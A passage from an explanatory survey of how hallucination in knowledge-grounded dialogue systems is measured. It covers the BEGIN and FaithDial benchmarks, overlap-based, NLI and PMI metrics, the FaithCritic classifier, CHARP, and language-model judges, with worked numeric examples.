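- CTRL-T5, which is T5 with the control codes for voice, lexical precision and entailment

This gave 12,288 responses. Three annotators read each one with K and the previous turn of the conversation, and labelled it fully attributable, not attributable or generic. A response that was only partly supported did not count as fully attributable.

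Krippendorff's alpha was 0.7. This measure of agreement is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. About 70% of the responses were not attributable, 23% were fully attributable and the rest were generic. If two annotators assigned labels at random in these proportions, they would disagree on about 45% of responses. An alpha of 0.7 means that the real annotators disagreed 30% as often, on roughly 13% of responses. That is good agreement for a task like this, but we cannot expect any metric to match the labels perfectly.

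### Eight metrics and their scores

All eight metrics compare the response with K, and none of them uses the human reply. They belong to four families:

- **Word overlap:** BLEU, ROUGE-L and word F1.
- **Similarity of meaning:** BERTScore compares word vectors, BLEURT is a neural network trained on human ratings of text, and BARTScore uses the probability that BART gives to one text when it has read the other.
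- **Questions and answers:** Q².
- **Entailment:** classifiers trained on NLI data.

Attributable responses tended to score higher than unattributable ones, but generic responses scored lowest. This is because "I'm not sure about that" shares hardly any words or meaning with a sentence about pancakes, while an invented claim about pancakes shares some of both. A measure of hallucination should score generic responses above unattributable ones, since a generic response contains no invented claims.

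The error could mislead a developer. Suppose a system gives unattributable replies on 50 of 100 turns, and these score 0.15 on average, while generic replies such as "I don't know" score 0.05. If the developer trains the system to admit ignorance on those 50 turns, its average score across all 100 turns falls by 0.05, although it has stopped hallucinating.

### Copied wording and support

In the most informative test, Dziri and colleagues divided the responses by density, which measures how long the copied spans are. Combining this division with the labels gives four groups. The table shows an invented response for each group, where K is the sentence "American pancakes are similar to Scotch pancakes or drop scones".

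| Response | Group | Density | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American pancakes are similar to Scotch pancakes | attributable, extractive | 7.0 | 0.82 |
| American pancakes are similar to Scotch eggs | unattributable, extractive | 5.1 | 0.71 |
| They're a lot like drop scones | attributable, abstractive | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| My grandmother made them every Sunday | unattributable, abstractive | 0.0 | 0.00 |

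A metric that measured only whether the supplied knowledge supports a response would score both attributable groups higher than both unattributable ones. In BEGIN, every metric gave unattributable extractive responses a higher average score than attributable abstractive ones. Word F1 does the same with the two middle rows here.

It helps to write the average score of a group as

score = c + a × (1 if attributable) + b × (1 if extractive)

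where a is the effect of support, b is the effect of wording and c is a constant. The average is c + a for attributable abstractive responses and c + b for unattributable extractive ones, so the result means that b is larger than a. It does not mean that a is zero. Q² still gave attributable abstractive responses higher scores than unattributable abstractive ones, so it did measure support to some extent when little copying was involved. But even for Q², copying made more difference to the score than support did. One likely reason is that when most of a response is copied, most of the questions about it have matching answers.

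A metric can look good on a benchmark without measuring support at all. Imagine 1,000 responses, of which 230 are attributable. Of these, 180 are extractive, compared with 120 of the 770 unattributable ones. A program that gives every extractive response 0.8 and every abstractive one 0.2 would then have these averages:

attributable: (180 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2) / 230 = 0.67

unattributable: (120 × 0.8 + 650 × 0.2) / 770 = 0.29

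The program's AUC would be 0.81, even though it would do no better than chance at separating supported from unsupported responses among only the extractive responses or only the abstractive ones. The numbers are invented, but word F1 has an AUC close to 0.81 on BEGIN.

Copying can be evidence that a response is supported, as long as the models continue to behave the same way. In the invented set, 60% of the extractive responses are supported but only 7% of the abstractive ones, so a developer who knows nothing else should trust the extractive ones more. That inference fails for a model that rewords almost everything and is usually right, which describes many current language models better than it describes GPT-2 or CTRL-T5.

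### Long documents

The metrics did worst when K was long. On CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, where K averages 215 and 271 words, attributable and unattributable responses scored nearly the same. On Wizard of Wikipedia, where K averages 27 words, the difference was much clearer.

Most of this follows from how word F1 is calculated. A long K keeps every score low, as it did for the human replies in CMU-DoG. It also contains more common English words, which narrows the gap between good and bad responses. Suppose a supported and an unsupported response have 15 words each. If K has 27 words and they share 10 and 5 words with it, their scores are 20/42 = 0.48 and 10/42 = 0.24. If K has 215 words, the supported response might still share 10 words but the unsupported one 8, and the scores are then 20/230 = 0.087 and 16/230 = 0.070.

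Metrics based on NLI or question answering don't have this problem with the formula, but long texts are harder for their component models too. *TRUE* grouped examples from several tasks by source length and found that its three best metrics all got worse beyond about 200 words. The decline was moderate, and an NLI model and Q² still had an AUC above 0.825 for the longest sources, those over 500 words. These were mostly news articles with summaries, since K averages only 23 to 26 words in the dialogue data that *TRUE* includes.

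The three datasets in BEGIN differ in topic, style and share of supported responses as well as in length. Models trained on CMU-DoG, for example, learn to give opinions of films. Length may therefore not be the only cause of the poor results. A cleaner test would take the Wizard of Wikipedia responses and gradually add more of the surrounding article to K.

Later results show the same pattern. In *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (2023), which also proposes a new metric, Nandwani and colleagues tested several metrics on 11,059 BEGIN responses. They counted generic responses as unfaithful and chose a cut-off for each metric on separate development data. BERTScore's F1 for finding attributable responses was 0.612 on Wizard of Wikipedia and 0.292 on CMU-DoG, while Q² scored 0.705 and 0.543. Part of the drop arises because a smaller share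 of the CMU-DoG responses are attributable, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. If generic responses are ignored, calling every response attributable would give an F1 of about 0.56 on Wizard of Wikipedia and 0.29 on CMU-DoG. BERTScore was hardly better than this baseline on either dataset, while Q² was clearly better on both.

### Training on altered sentences

A classifier trained on ordinary NLI data can learn that high word overlap usually means entailment. Dziri and colleagues therefore made an adversarial training set by altering supported text in three ways, so that the unsupported responses look very much like supported ones. The table shows each alteration applied to a K written for illustration, "Rodney Mullen invented the kickflip".

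| Alteration | Result | Word F1 with K |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an entity with another | Tony Hawk invented the kickflip | 0.60 |
| Replace a verb | Rodney Mullen banned the kickflip | 0.80 |
| Exchange the roles | The kickflip invented Rodney Mullen | 1.00 |

A classifier that relies on overlap would accept all three, so training on such examples should push it to compare meanings. But swapping roles often produces nonsense that is too easy to reject, as in the training data for Neural Path Hunter's critic. The set also concentrates on small distortions of K, whereas many real hallucinations are additions, such as opinions and personal experiences.

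The best classifier had a macro F1 of 45.9 out of 100. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the rare "generic" label counts as much as the common "not attributable" one. A program that labelled every response "not attributable" would have an F1 of about 83 for that label and 0 for the other two, which averages to 27.5. The best classifier scored well above that but was still far from reliable.

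### Uneven labels, older models and short contexts

The uneven labels can make a useless metric look good. Kulkarni and colleagues left out the generic responses and treated the task as deciding whether a response was hallucinated. Two of their metrics called almost every response hallucinated, so the accuracy of those two roughly equals the share of hallucinated responses in each dataset. The last column gives weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two labels in proportion to how common each label is.

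| Dataset | Responses | Hallucinated (%) | Weighted F1 when nearly everything is called hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-DoG | 2,950 | 83 | 0.75 |
| Topical-Chat | 3,805 | 82 | 0.74 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 3,601 | 61 | 0.47 |

A metric can reach a weighted F1 of 0.75 here without any ability to detect hallucination. Kulkarni and colleagues call such success a "mirage". The problem also affected their proposed ensemble of five metrics, which scored 0.85 on Wizard of Wikipedia but labelled all but one response hallucinated on each of the other two datasets. Even GPT-4 as a judge, which scored 0.84 and 0.71 on those two datasets, beat the trivial result on only one of them.

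For metrics with continuous scores, Kulkarni and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve and give 0.50 as the result of guessing. Guessing actually gives an area equal to the share of positive examples, so 0.50 is right only when half are positive. If hallucinated responses are the positives, that share is 0.83 on CMU-DoG, and the 0.73 they report for Q² there would be worse than guessing. Nandwani and colleagues found that Q² had a ROC AUC of 0.795 on BEGIN as a whole, and guessing always gives a ROC AUC of 0.50. The low results for Q² may therefore come from how Kulkarni and colleagues ran or thresholded it.

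The four models are old and small by current standards. CTRL-T5 was trained to reuse the words of K, so it probably wrote many of the extractive responses. A metric that only recognised CTRL-T5's style would therefore appear partly able to detect support. Current language models make fewer and subtler errors, and BEGIN provides little evidence about how well a metric would detect them.

Annotators also saw only one previous turn. In one example from Nandwani and colleagues, the user asks "What genre is it? :)" and the model answers "it is a comedy". The previous turn doesn't name the film, so an annotator has to assume it is *Home Alone* because K describes that film as a comedy. The guess is safe here, but if K covered two films, the annotator could not tell whether the answer was right.

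Some labels are wrong. *TRUE* rechecked 100 random examples from its 11 datasets, which include the first version of BEGIN, and found labelling errors in 10. It also found errors in 35 of 80 examples where its three best metrics all disagreed with the label, so when a good metric disagrees with a label, the metric is sometimes right.

### The first version of BEGIN

Results on the two versions of BEGIN are easy to confuse. *TRUE* used 836 examples from the first version, which has responses from two systems trained only on Wizard of Wikipedia. Annotators labelled these responses sentence by sentence. The table compares AUC on this version and on the 1,088 responses that Honovich and colleagues collected for Q².

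| Metric | First version of BEGIN | Responses collected for Q² |
|---|---|---|
| Word F1 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| BERTScore | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Q², rebuilt with larger models | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Average of Q² and two NLI metrics | 0.86 | 0.83 |

On the first version of BEGIN, counting shared words did as well as three elaborate metrics together, because supported responses used far more of K's words than unsupported ones did. Mean word F1 with K was 0.553 for supported responses and 0.207 for unsupported ones. The means were closer, at 0.368 and 0.264, in the responses collected for Q², where Honovich and colleagues had picked unsupported responses that read well.

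Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, found another shortcut. One of the two systems in the first version used "I" more often than the other and also hallucinated more often, so the word had a correlation of −0.35 with the faithful label, compared with −0.03 in the responses collected for Q².

Steen and colleagues wanted to stop an NLI model from rejecting harmless personal remarks, such as "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes", which Honovich and colleagues had labelled faithful. They added such remarks to NLI training examples without changing the labels, so that the model would learn to ignore them. They also subtracted the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, and averaged 15 slightly different runs of the model. Together these changes raised AUC from 0.80 to 0.89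 on the responses collected for Q², but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.79 on BEGIN. A model that treats the word "I" as a sign of unfaithfulness has an advantage on BEGIN, and the training removed some of it.

### PMI-Faith

The metric that Nandwani and colleagues propose, PMI-Faith, does not compare texts directly. It measures how much more probable a response becomes when a language model can read K:

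PMI-Faith = log [P(u | K, H) / P(u | H)]

Here P(u | K, H) is the probability that the model gives to the response u after reading the knowledge and the conversation, and P(u | H) is its probability after the conversation alone. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two events are associated. A language model assigns probabilities one word at a time, so the score is also a sum over words:

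PMI-Faith = Σ log [P(uₜ | K, H, u₁…uₜ₋₁) / P(uₜ | H, u₁…uₜ₋₁)]

In one of their examples, a user asks whether a Social Security account is free, and the document mentions "a free my Social Security account". The response "Yes, of course" is correct but shares no words with the document, so its word F1 is 0. Suppose a language model gives this response a probability of 0.06 with the document and 0.03 without it. PMI-Faith is then log 2, or 0.69. If adding the document lowers the probability of "No, it costs ten dollars" from 0.001 to 0.0001, that response scores log 0.1, or −2.3.

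The metric needs no training, and any language model can supply the probabilities. Nandwani and colleagues tried eight, with up to 7 billion parameters. The choice changed F1 by only about 0.02, so they used a small one, BLOOM with 560 million parameters. The table gives results on BEGIN for finding attributable responses.

| Metric | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
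| Word F1 | 0.401 | 0.785 | 0.531 | 0.677 | 0.804 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.487 | 0.552 | 0.518 | 0.760 | 0.781 |
| BERTScore | 0.459 | 0.673 | 0.546 | 0.739 | 0.796 |
| Q² | 0.517 | 0.744 | 0.610 | 0.779 | 0.795 |
| PMI-Faith without the conversation | 0.592 | 0.704 | 0.643 | 0.818 | 0.861 |
| PMI-Faith | 0.607 | 0.818 | 0.697 | 0.834 | 0.907 |

Word F1, ROUGE-L and BERTScore were less accurate than rejecting every response, which would be right 76.7% of the time. Word F1 had a slightly higher AUC than Q², even though Q² is much slower. PMI-Faith was clearly the best of these metrics. It beat Q² on all three datasets, with an F1 of 0.663 on CMU-DoG, 0.584 on Topical-Chat and 0.771 on Wizard of Wikipedia. Only a classifier that Dziri and colleagues trained for FaithDial did better on Wizard of Wikipedia (0.794), but it was trained on replies from that dataset and almost completely failed on Topical-Chat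 (0.039).

Including the conversation raised PMI-Faith's F1 from 0.643 to 0.697. The *Home Alone* exchange shows why. Q² doesn't use the user's question, and it turns "it is a comedy" into the question "What is it called?", with the answer "a comedy". The answer from K is "home alone", so Q² rejects a correct reply. PMI-Faith accepts the reply because its model's input includes the user's question about the genre.

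PMI-Faith is still not accurate enough to approve individual responses. Its precision of 0.607 means that 39% of the responses it accepts are not fully attributable.

Its formula also suggests that it might fail the density test. Language models give high probability to text that repeats their input, so copying raises the score even when the claim as a whole is wrong. Suppose K makes each of the first six words of "American pancakes are similar to Scotch eggs" three times as probable. Together they add 6 × log 3, or 6.6. If K also cuts the probability of "eggs" from 0.05 to 0.001, that word subtracts 3.9. The total is 2.7, well above the 0.69 for "Yes, of course". An invented remark after a copied sentence may not lower the score, since K leaves the remark's probability about the same. The probabilities here are made up, and the good overall result doesn't show how often such errors score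 well.

Nandwani and colleagues also used the metric to choose the words of a reply. Their method maximises

(1 − α) × log P(u | K, H) + α × PMI-Faith

which simplifies to log P(u | K, H) − α × log P(u | H). The second term penalises whatever the model would have been likely to say without K. With moderate settings, the share of replies that people judged faithful rose from 69% to 80% on Topical-Chat and from 52% to 60% on MultiDoc2Dial, a set of conversations in which an agent answers from documents. These figures come from only 50 conversations per dataset, so the smaller gain amounts to about four replies. The share of grammatical replies fell by three or four points. With α = 1 and no restriction to probable words, the model stopped producing English, and one reply began "Cheyne Lauren sisters Vel Lauren wear Ralph".

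## FaithDial: correcting the human answers and comparing models again

BEGIN leaves out the human replies because they may themselves go beyond K. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri and colleagues checked how often this happens. Two linguists labelled 200 random human replies from each of three datasets. The table gives the results in percent.

| Dataset | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Faithful | Uncooperative | Generic |
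|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 19.7 | 42.3 | 24.1 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| CMU-DoG | 61.4 | 5.1 | 16.2 | 4.1 | 13.2 |
| Topical-Chat | 46.8 | 17.1 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 12.7 |

In Wizard of Wikipedia, 62.0% of the replies contained at least some hallucination, compared with 66.5% in CMU-DoG and 63.9% in Topical-Chat. The linguists who labelled these replies agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.83 and 0.89. Four crowdworkers then labelled 4,000 more replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and found at least some hallucination in 74.4% of them.

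In one example, K says that science fiction often explores the consequences of scientific innovations. The wizard recommends the television series *Fringe* and calls it incredibly well written, which K does not support.

Such replies are the target for every metric that compares a response with the reference, including ordinary F1, Rare F1 and BLEU. A program that reproduced the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia word for word would get the maximum score on all of them while hallucinating in 62% of its responses. An always faithful model would have to depart from the reference in about six turns out of ten, and would usually score lower for it. Models trained on these replies can hallucinate more often than the people who wrote them. DoHA, the version of BART in BEGIN, hallucinated in 68.5% of its responses after training on Wizard of Wikipedia.

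### Whether an opinion counts as a hallucination

Opinions, feelings and personal experiences made up 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in Topical-Chat, so one can object that most of the speakers were just making conversation. Dziri and colleagues accept that such remarks are natural, but add that speakers who made them often ignored K.

Researchers differ on what a response may contain beyond K. Rashkin and colleagues, who introduced the control codes for dialogue, do not allow the system to make subjective statements such as "I love dogs, too!" *TRUE* does not check opinions or small talk. The judge prompt in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* allows filler with no factual content. It also accepts the conversation as a source alongside K, as does *HalluDial* (2024), a later benchmark. The audit was also stricter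 on this point, since its annotation form listed information repeated from the other speaker as a kind of unsupported content.

If opinions and experiences didn't count as hallucinations, the share of replies with a hallucination would fall to about 30% in Wizard of Wikipedia, 29% in CMU-DoG and 25% in Topical-Chat. These figures are rough because one reply can contain both an opinion or experience and an unsupported fact. Some of the remaining facts may also come from other sentences on the wizard's screen. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on how hallucination is defined, but even a lenient definition probably wouldn't eliminate it.

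The objection also applies better to people than to models. When a model learns to write that it loves surfing, the claim is false, even though the wizard who first wrote it may well have been telling the truth. After training on these replies, GPT-2 answered a question about cinematography by claiming more than 15 years of experience in photography.

### Editing the conversations

For FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues had crowdworkers correct conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. They chose this dataset because its K is short and because its hallucinated replies often contain something worth keeping. In the new version the wizard is a bot that relies only on K. Ten workers followed these rules:

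- If a reply was hallucinated, they replaced the unsupported content with content from K, in other words. They were not allowed to copy segments of K, and an automatic check helped to enforce this.
- If K did not answer the question, the bot had to admit that it didn't know and then offer what K did contain.
- If a reply was generic, they added information from K.
- If a reply was faithful but uncooperative, they made it fit the conversation.

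The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies, 21,447 in all. They also changed 28.1% of the other speaker's turns, mostly because those turns no longer made sense after the new replies. The resulting dataset has 5,649 conversations. Three new workers judged 500 of the edited replies and, by majority vote, found 94.4% faithful. In the original data, workers had found only 20.9% faithful.

In one conversation, a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The supplied knowledge defines surfing. In the original response, the wizard says it loves to surf and finds riding a wave exhilarating. In the edited response, it says that it is a virtual bot and cannot surf, sympathises with the user's fear of sharks, and explains what a surfer does.

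Overlap with K barely registers this correction. By my count of words, 11 of the original reply's 26 words occur in K, which has 36, so its Knowledge F1 is 22/62 = 0.35. The edited reply shares 16 of its 50 words, for a score of 32/86 = 0.37. Lexical precision even falls, from 0.42 to 0.32, because the apology and the sympathy use words that K lacks. (The edited reply also contains "the forward or deep face of a", seven consecutive words of K, so the ban on copying was not absolute.)

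### FaithCritic

The corrections also provided training data for a classifier, called a critic. The dataset, FaithCritic, contains about 34,000 replies, each paired with its K. The 14,000 unfaithful examples are original replies that workers had labelled as hallucinated. The 20,000 faithful ones are edited replies and original replies that needed no correction. Dziri and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a language model often used for classification, to tell the two apart.

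The critic was right on 86.5% of FaithCritic's test examples and 71.6% of BEGIN's, which it had not seen in training. The same model trained on MNLI, a general NLI dataset, reached 61.1% on BEGIN, and versions trained on two datasets of contradictions in dialogue reached 58.8% and 59.8%, so training on faithfulness in dialogue helped. But 71.6% is still modest, because calling every response unfaithful would be right about 66% of the time on the sample from the first version of BEGIN that *TRUE* used, and about 77% of the time on the later version.

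The transfer also worked in the other direction. The MNLI model scored 81.6% on FaithCritic, only five points below the critic, so general NLI training provides most of what this test requires.

Later results suggest that the critic works best close to its training data. Kulkarni and colleagues measured a weighted F1 of 0.83 on the Wizard of Wikipedia part of BEGIN. The critic's scores of 0.77 on CMU-DoG and 0.74 on Topical-Chat are about what a classifier would get by labeling nearly every response hallucinated. On HaluEval, a benchmark with ChatGPT responses, the critic scored 0.49 for dialogue and 0.53 for question answering, no better than guessing. Researchers still use it, including Yang and colleagues in 2025.

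### Overlap beside human judgement

Dziri and colleagues then trained several versions of T5 on the original data, on FaithDial, or on one after the other. Besides plain T5 and T5 with control codes, they tested two other methods:

- **Loss truncation** drops training examples that the model finds very hard to predict, on the assumption that many of them are hallucinated.
- **InfoNCE** teaches the model to distinguish a faithful reply from unfaithful ones. The unfaithful replies include hallucinated originals and replies that another model wrote from an altered K, with an entity or verb replaced.

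InfoNCE adds the following term to the training loss:

loss = −log [exp(c · x⁺) / Σ exp(c · x)]

Here c is a vector for the conversation and K, and x⁺ is a vector for the faithful reply. The sum runs over the faithful reply and up to eight unfaithful ones. The loss is small when c is much closer to the faithful reply than to the others. If c · x⁺ is 2 and two unfaithful replies each score 0, the loss is −log(7.39/9.39) = 0.24. If all three replies score the same, the loss is log 3 = 1.10.

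Three people rated each of 200 responses per system on the FaithDial test set. They marked hallucinations and rated the faithful responses from 1 to 4 for cooperativeness and abstractiveness. In the table, "overlap" means Knowledge F1, and BLEU compares the response with the corrected human reply.

| Training data | Model | Overlap with K | BLEU | Hallucinated, critic (%) | Hallucinated, people (%) | Cooperative | Abstractive |
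|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | T5 | 61.7 | 9.5 | 46.5 | 55.8 | 2.97 | 1.95 |
| Original | T5 with codes | 65.2 | 9.9 | 45.2 | 44.2 | 1.97 | 0.92 |
| Original | T5 with loss truncation | 65.0 | 9.8 | 41.4 | 42.5 | 2.87 | 1.87 |
| FaithDial | T5 | 59.2 | 10.3 | 4.3 | 23.2 | 3.63 | 2.43 |
| FaithDial | T5 with codes | 62.2 | 10.4 | 5.7 | 20.8 | 2.55 | 1.42 |
| FaithDial | T5 with loss truncation | 59.1 | 10.2 | 4.0 | 24.2 | 3.59 | 2.42 |
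| FaithDial | T5 with InfoNCE | 55.8 | 10.9 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 3.79 | 2.92 |
| Original, then FaithDial | T5 | 57.5 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 20.9 | 3.59 | 2.44 |

T5 with InfoNCE had the lowest overlap of the eight systems and also the fewest hallucinations. Plain T5 trained on the original data had more overlap (61.7 against 55.8) but hallucinated almost three times as often. Across all eight systems, the rank correlation between overlap and the human hallucination rate is about +0.6, so systems with higher overlap tended to hallucinate more. Anyone choosing a system by Knowledge F1 would have picked T5 with codes, trained on the original data, which hallucinated in 44.2% of its responses.

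The codes did reduce hallucination there, from 55.8% to 44.2%, and overlap rose as it should. But cooperativeness fell by a full point and abstractiveness by about as much. (The abstractiveness score of 0.92 lies below the bottom of the stated scale, so either the scale or the number must be wrong.)

BLEU against the corrected replies tracked hallucination much better than overlap with K did, with a rank correlation of about −0.9. Comparison with human replies can therefore work well once those replies are faithful. However, this result may overstate how well BLEU measures faithfulness, because models trained on FaithDial also learn its style, and BLEU rewards both. Q² had the same rank correlation with the human ratings, but it gave nearly the same score to some systems with different hallucination rates. Loss truncation on the original data scored 79.4 and plain T5 on FaithDial scored 79.5,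 although people found hallucinations in 42.5% of the first system's responses and 23.2% of the second's.

The critic clearly separated the two kinds of training data, but its rates for the models trained on FaithDial are far too low. It flagged 4.3% of plain T5's responses, while people found hallucinations in 23.2%, possibly because all the edited replies in the critic's training data were labelled faithful. If the critic learned to recognise the style of those replies, it would also classify responses that imitate them as faithful.

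Small differences within the FaithDial group mean little. Dziri and colleagues mark even the gap between 19.9% and 20.8% as statistically significant, but it amounts to about two responses in 200.

### When the rankings agree

Overlap is not always misleading. Among the three models trained on the original data, the two with higher overlap hallucinated less than plain T5. The audit found a similar pattern on Wizard of Wikipedia, where ROUGE-L overlap with K was 27.0 for GPT-2, 30.6 for DoHA, 36.1 for the human replies and 51.3 for GPT-2 with codes, and the hallucination rate fell in that order. But on CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, the human replies had the lowest ROUGE-L, at 4.1 and 1.2, and still hallucinated slightly less than any of the models.

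More evidence comes from Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, who tried to remove hallucination from a trained model directly. They train a copy of the model on hallucinated replies, then subtract the change this makes to its weights:

θ′ = θ₀ − λ(θₕ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the original model, θₕ the copy and λ the strength of the correction. This simple version treats all weights alike. Elastic weight removal, their own method, adjusts the subtraction for each weight according to how strongly it affects the output.

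They used Flan-T5, a T5 model with extra training on instructions, and the original Wizard of Wikipedia data. Three graduate students judged 72.3% of the plain model's replies attributable, 85.5% with control codes, and 96.8% with codes and weight removal. Knowledge F1 rose in the same order, from 78.6 to 82.3 and 87.7. Cooperativeness fell from 1.74 to 1.58 and 1.50 on a three-point scale, and the students also found less paraphrasing. A rival method, Quark, had the highest Knowledge F1 (90.2) but came second for attribution (93.1%). Overlap was therefore a good but imperfect guide to attribution here, and some of the improvement came with more copying.

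Dziri and colleagues also tested T5 trained on FaithDial against T5 trained on each dataset's own human replies.

| Tested on | Trained on | Overlap with K | Hallucinated, critic (%) | Hallucinated, people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | Topical-Chat | 6.6 | 95.0 | 71.4 |
| Topical-Chat | FaithDial | 12.5 | 59.3 | 41.0 |
| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 1.9 | 95.5 | 68.4 |
| CMU-DoG | FaithDial | 17.1 | 21.8 | 48.4 |
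| Wizard of Wikipedia | Wizard of Wikipedia | 59.6 | 57.9 | 48.0 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | FaithDial | 57.4 | 7.7 | 24.2 |

On Topical-Chat and CMU-DoG, overlap ranked the two models correctly. The models trained on those datasets had learned to chat while making little use of K. Asked about *Mean Girls*, for instance, the CMU-DoG model said the film was really good and would probably win Oscars. The model trained on FaithDial gave the year, the director and the genre from K. Overlap easily detects the difference between using K and ignoring it.

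Both models used K heavily on Wizard of Wikipedia. The first tended to mix K's wording with invented remarks, while the second had learned to paraphrase K and to respond that it lacked the information when it did. The first model scored higher on overlap despite being less faithful, although only by 2.2 points.

Overlap and human judgement thus tend to agree when one model hardly uses K, or when the models share training data and phrase K similarly. They can disagree when the training data change how a model words its replies, so a developer who replaces old training data with better data could mistake an improvement for a loss.

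### What FaithDial taught models to ignore

FaithDial also has a weakness, which is that restating K is nearly always acceptable, whatever the user said. K is the sentence the wizard originally chose for that turn, and the bot must present it even when it does not answer the question. Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024), in *CHARP*, call this weakness an annotation artefact, a regularity in the data that lets a model succeed without doing the whole task.

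They first removed the conversation from the input of GODEL, a dialogue model that they had trained on FaithDial. BLEU against the reference fell from 15.5 to 13.1. But the critic's hallucination rate fell from 0.3% to 0.0%, and BERTScore with K rose from 80.5 to 82.1. By these two measures, the model was more faithful without the user's question in its input.

CHARP tests whether a model uses the conversation. Annotators rewrote 1,080 examples from FaithDial's validation data so that K contains two facts, only one of them relevant. Each example has an easy version, where the last question makes sense on its own, and a hard version, where the model needs an earlier turn to understand it, for a total of 2,160 examples.

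In one hard example, a user in a conversation about cupcakes asks "What is the most popular topping?" K begins "The most popular topping for pizza is pepperoni", then adds that, "on the other hand", cupcakes usually have chocolate icing and sprinkles. The table shows four models' answers, scored against the 21 words of K.

| Response | Annotators' verdict | Lexical precision | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
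| All of K, word for word (Flan-T5) | copies everything | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The most popular topping for cupcakes is chocolate icing and sprinkles (ChatGPT) | correct | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| The most popular topping for pizza is pepperoni (GODEL) | irrelevant fact | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Chocolate icing and sprinkles are commonly used as toppings for cupcakes (Mixtral) | correct | 0.64 | 0.44 |

GODEL's answer is faithful to K but useless to someone decorating cupcakes, yet it scores higher than Mixtral's correct answer on both metrics. K supports the first three answers, so even a perfect test of support would pass all of them. A reader can tell that the pizza is irrelevant only from the conversation.

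Annotators sorted each response into a correct category or one of six kinds of error. The next table combines some of the error types. "Poor selection" means the response restates all of K or only the irrelevant fact. "Invention" covers extra information from outside K and other severe errors. The last three columns are for the hard version, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct, easy | Correct, hard | Poor selection | Invention | Hallucinated, critic |
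|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, trained on FaithDial | 23 | 10 | 69 | 0 | 1.9 |
| GODEL, trained on FaithDial | 21 | 13 | 67 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 2, trained on FaithDial | 36 | 27 | 54 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Llama 2, three examples in the prompt | 26 | 13 | 9 | 69 | 54.0 |
| Mixtral, three examples in the prompt | 71 | 64 | 9 | 18 | 16.3 |
| ChatGPT, three examples in the prompt | 66 | 56 | 7 | 25 | 22.8 |

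A developer who relied on the critic would choose GODEL, which answered 13% of the hard questions correctly, over Mixtral, which answered 64%. GODEL also scored higher on BERTScore with K, by 81.7 to 70.0.

The cause is less clear. The easy questions do not depend on earlier turns, yet the smaller models failed on more than three quarters of them. Ghaddar and colleagues say that poor results on the easy version suggest a mismatch between the test and the training data. Training on FaithDial never taught these models to choose between two facts. The test is therefore good evidence that they restate K without selecting from it, but weaker evidence that they ignore earlier turns. Mixtral and ChatGPT also scored 7 and 10 points lower on the hard version.

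The Llama 2 results further complicate the case against FaithDial. Training the model on FaithDial raised the share of correct answers on the hard version from 13% to 27% and almost eliminated invention, but it also raised poor selection from 9% to 54%.

Ghaddar and colleagues also argue that the critic relies too much on shared words. It flagged 16.0% of CHARP's reference responses, compared with 0.4% of FaithDial's. CHARP's references often draw on the conversation. In one, a user's sister is a baker in France, K describes bakeries in France and Germany, and the reply suggests that the sister could move to Germany. K contains nothing about the sister, so it would be somewhat reasonable for a critic that reads only K to flag the reply.

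The critic was better at measuring invented content than this objection suggests. Its rates for Mixtral and ChatGPT are close to the annotators', although the totals could match even if the critic flagged the wrong responses.

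## Language models as judges of grounding

The FaithDial critic reads only K and was trained on faithfulness labels from one dataset. A general language model can read K, the conversation and a written definition of support in a single prompt and give a verdict without task-specific training. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. Many benchmarks now rely on judges, although some still report overlap-based scores as well.

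### From a prompt to a score

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, print the prompts they gave their judges. In one of them, the judge receives the user's request, the source and the response, and works as follows:

1. It splits the response into sentences.
2. It labels each sentence "supported", "unsupported", "contradictory" or "no_rad". The last label is for opinions, greetings and other sentences that need no source.
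3. It gives a short reason, and copies out the excerpt that supports or contradicts the sentence.

A program then combines the labels. In their example, the source is "Apples are red fruits. Bananas are yellow fruits." The table also includes lexical precision for comparison.

| Sentence in the response | Label | Lexical precision |
|---|---|---|
| Apples are red. | supported | 1.00 |
| Bananas are green. | contradictory | 0.67 |
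| Bananas are cheaper than apples. | unsupported | 0.60 |
| Enjoy your fruit! | no_rad | 0.00 |

Jacovi and colleagues accept a response only if every sentence that needs support has it, so this response fails. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit for evaluating retrieval systems, instead computes the share of claims that are supported, which would be 1/3 here. The strict rule fails long responses more often. If each sentence independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, a 10-sentence response passes 82% of the time and a 30-sentence response passes 55% of the time.

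A judge that reads correctly can handle cases that word matching gets wrong. Given the sentence about Italian influence on French cuisine, it would reject the response with the roles reversed and the one with "not" added, and accept "Italian cooking shaped French food enormously back then". It could also accept "Yes, from Italy", which shares no words with K, because the prompt can include the user's question. Researchers have to test real judges against human labels to find out how often they get such cases right.

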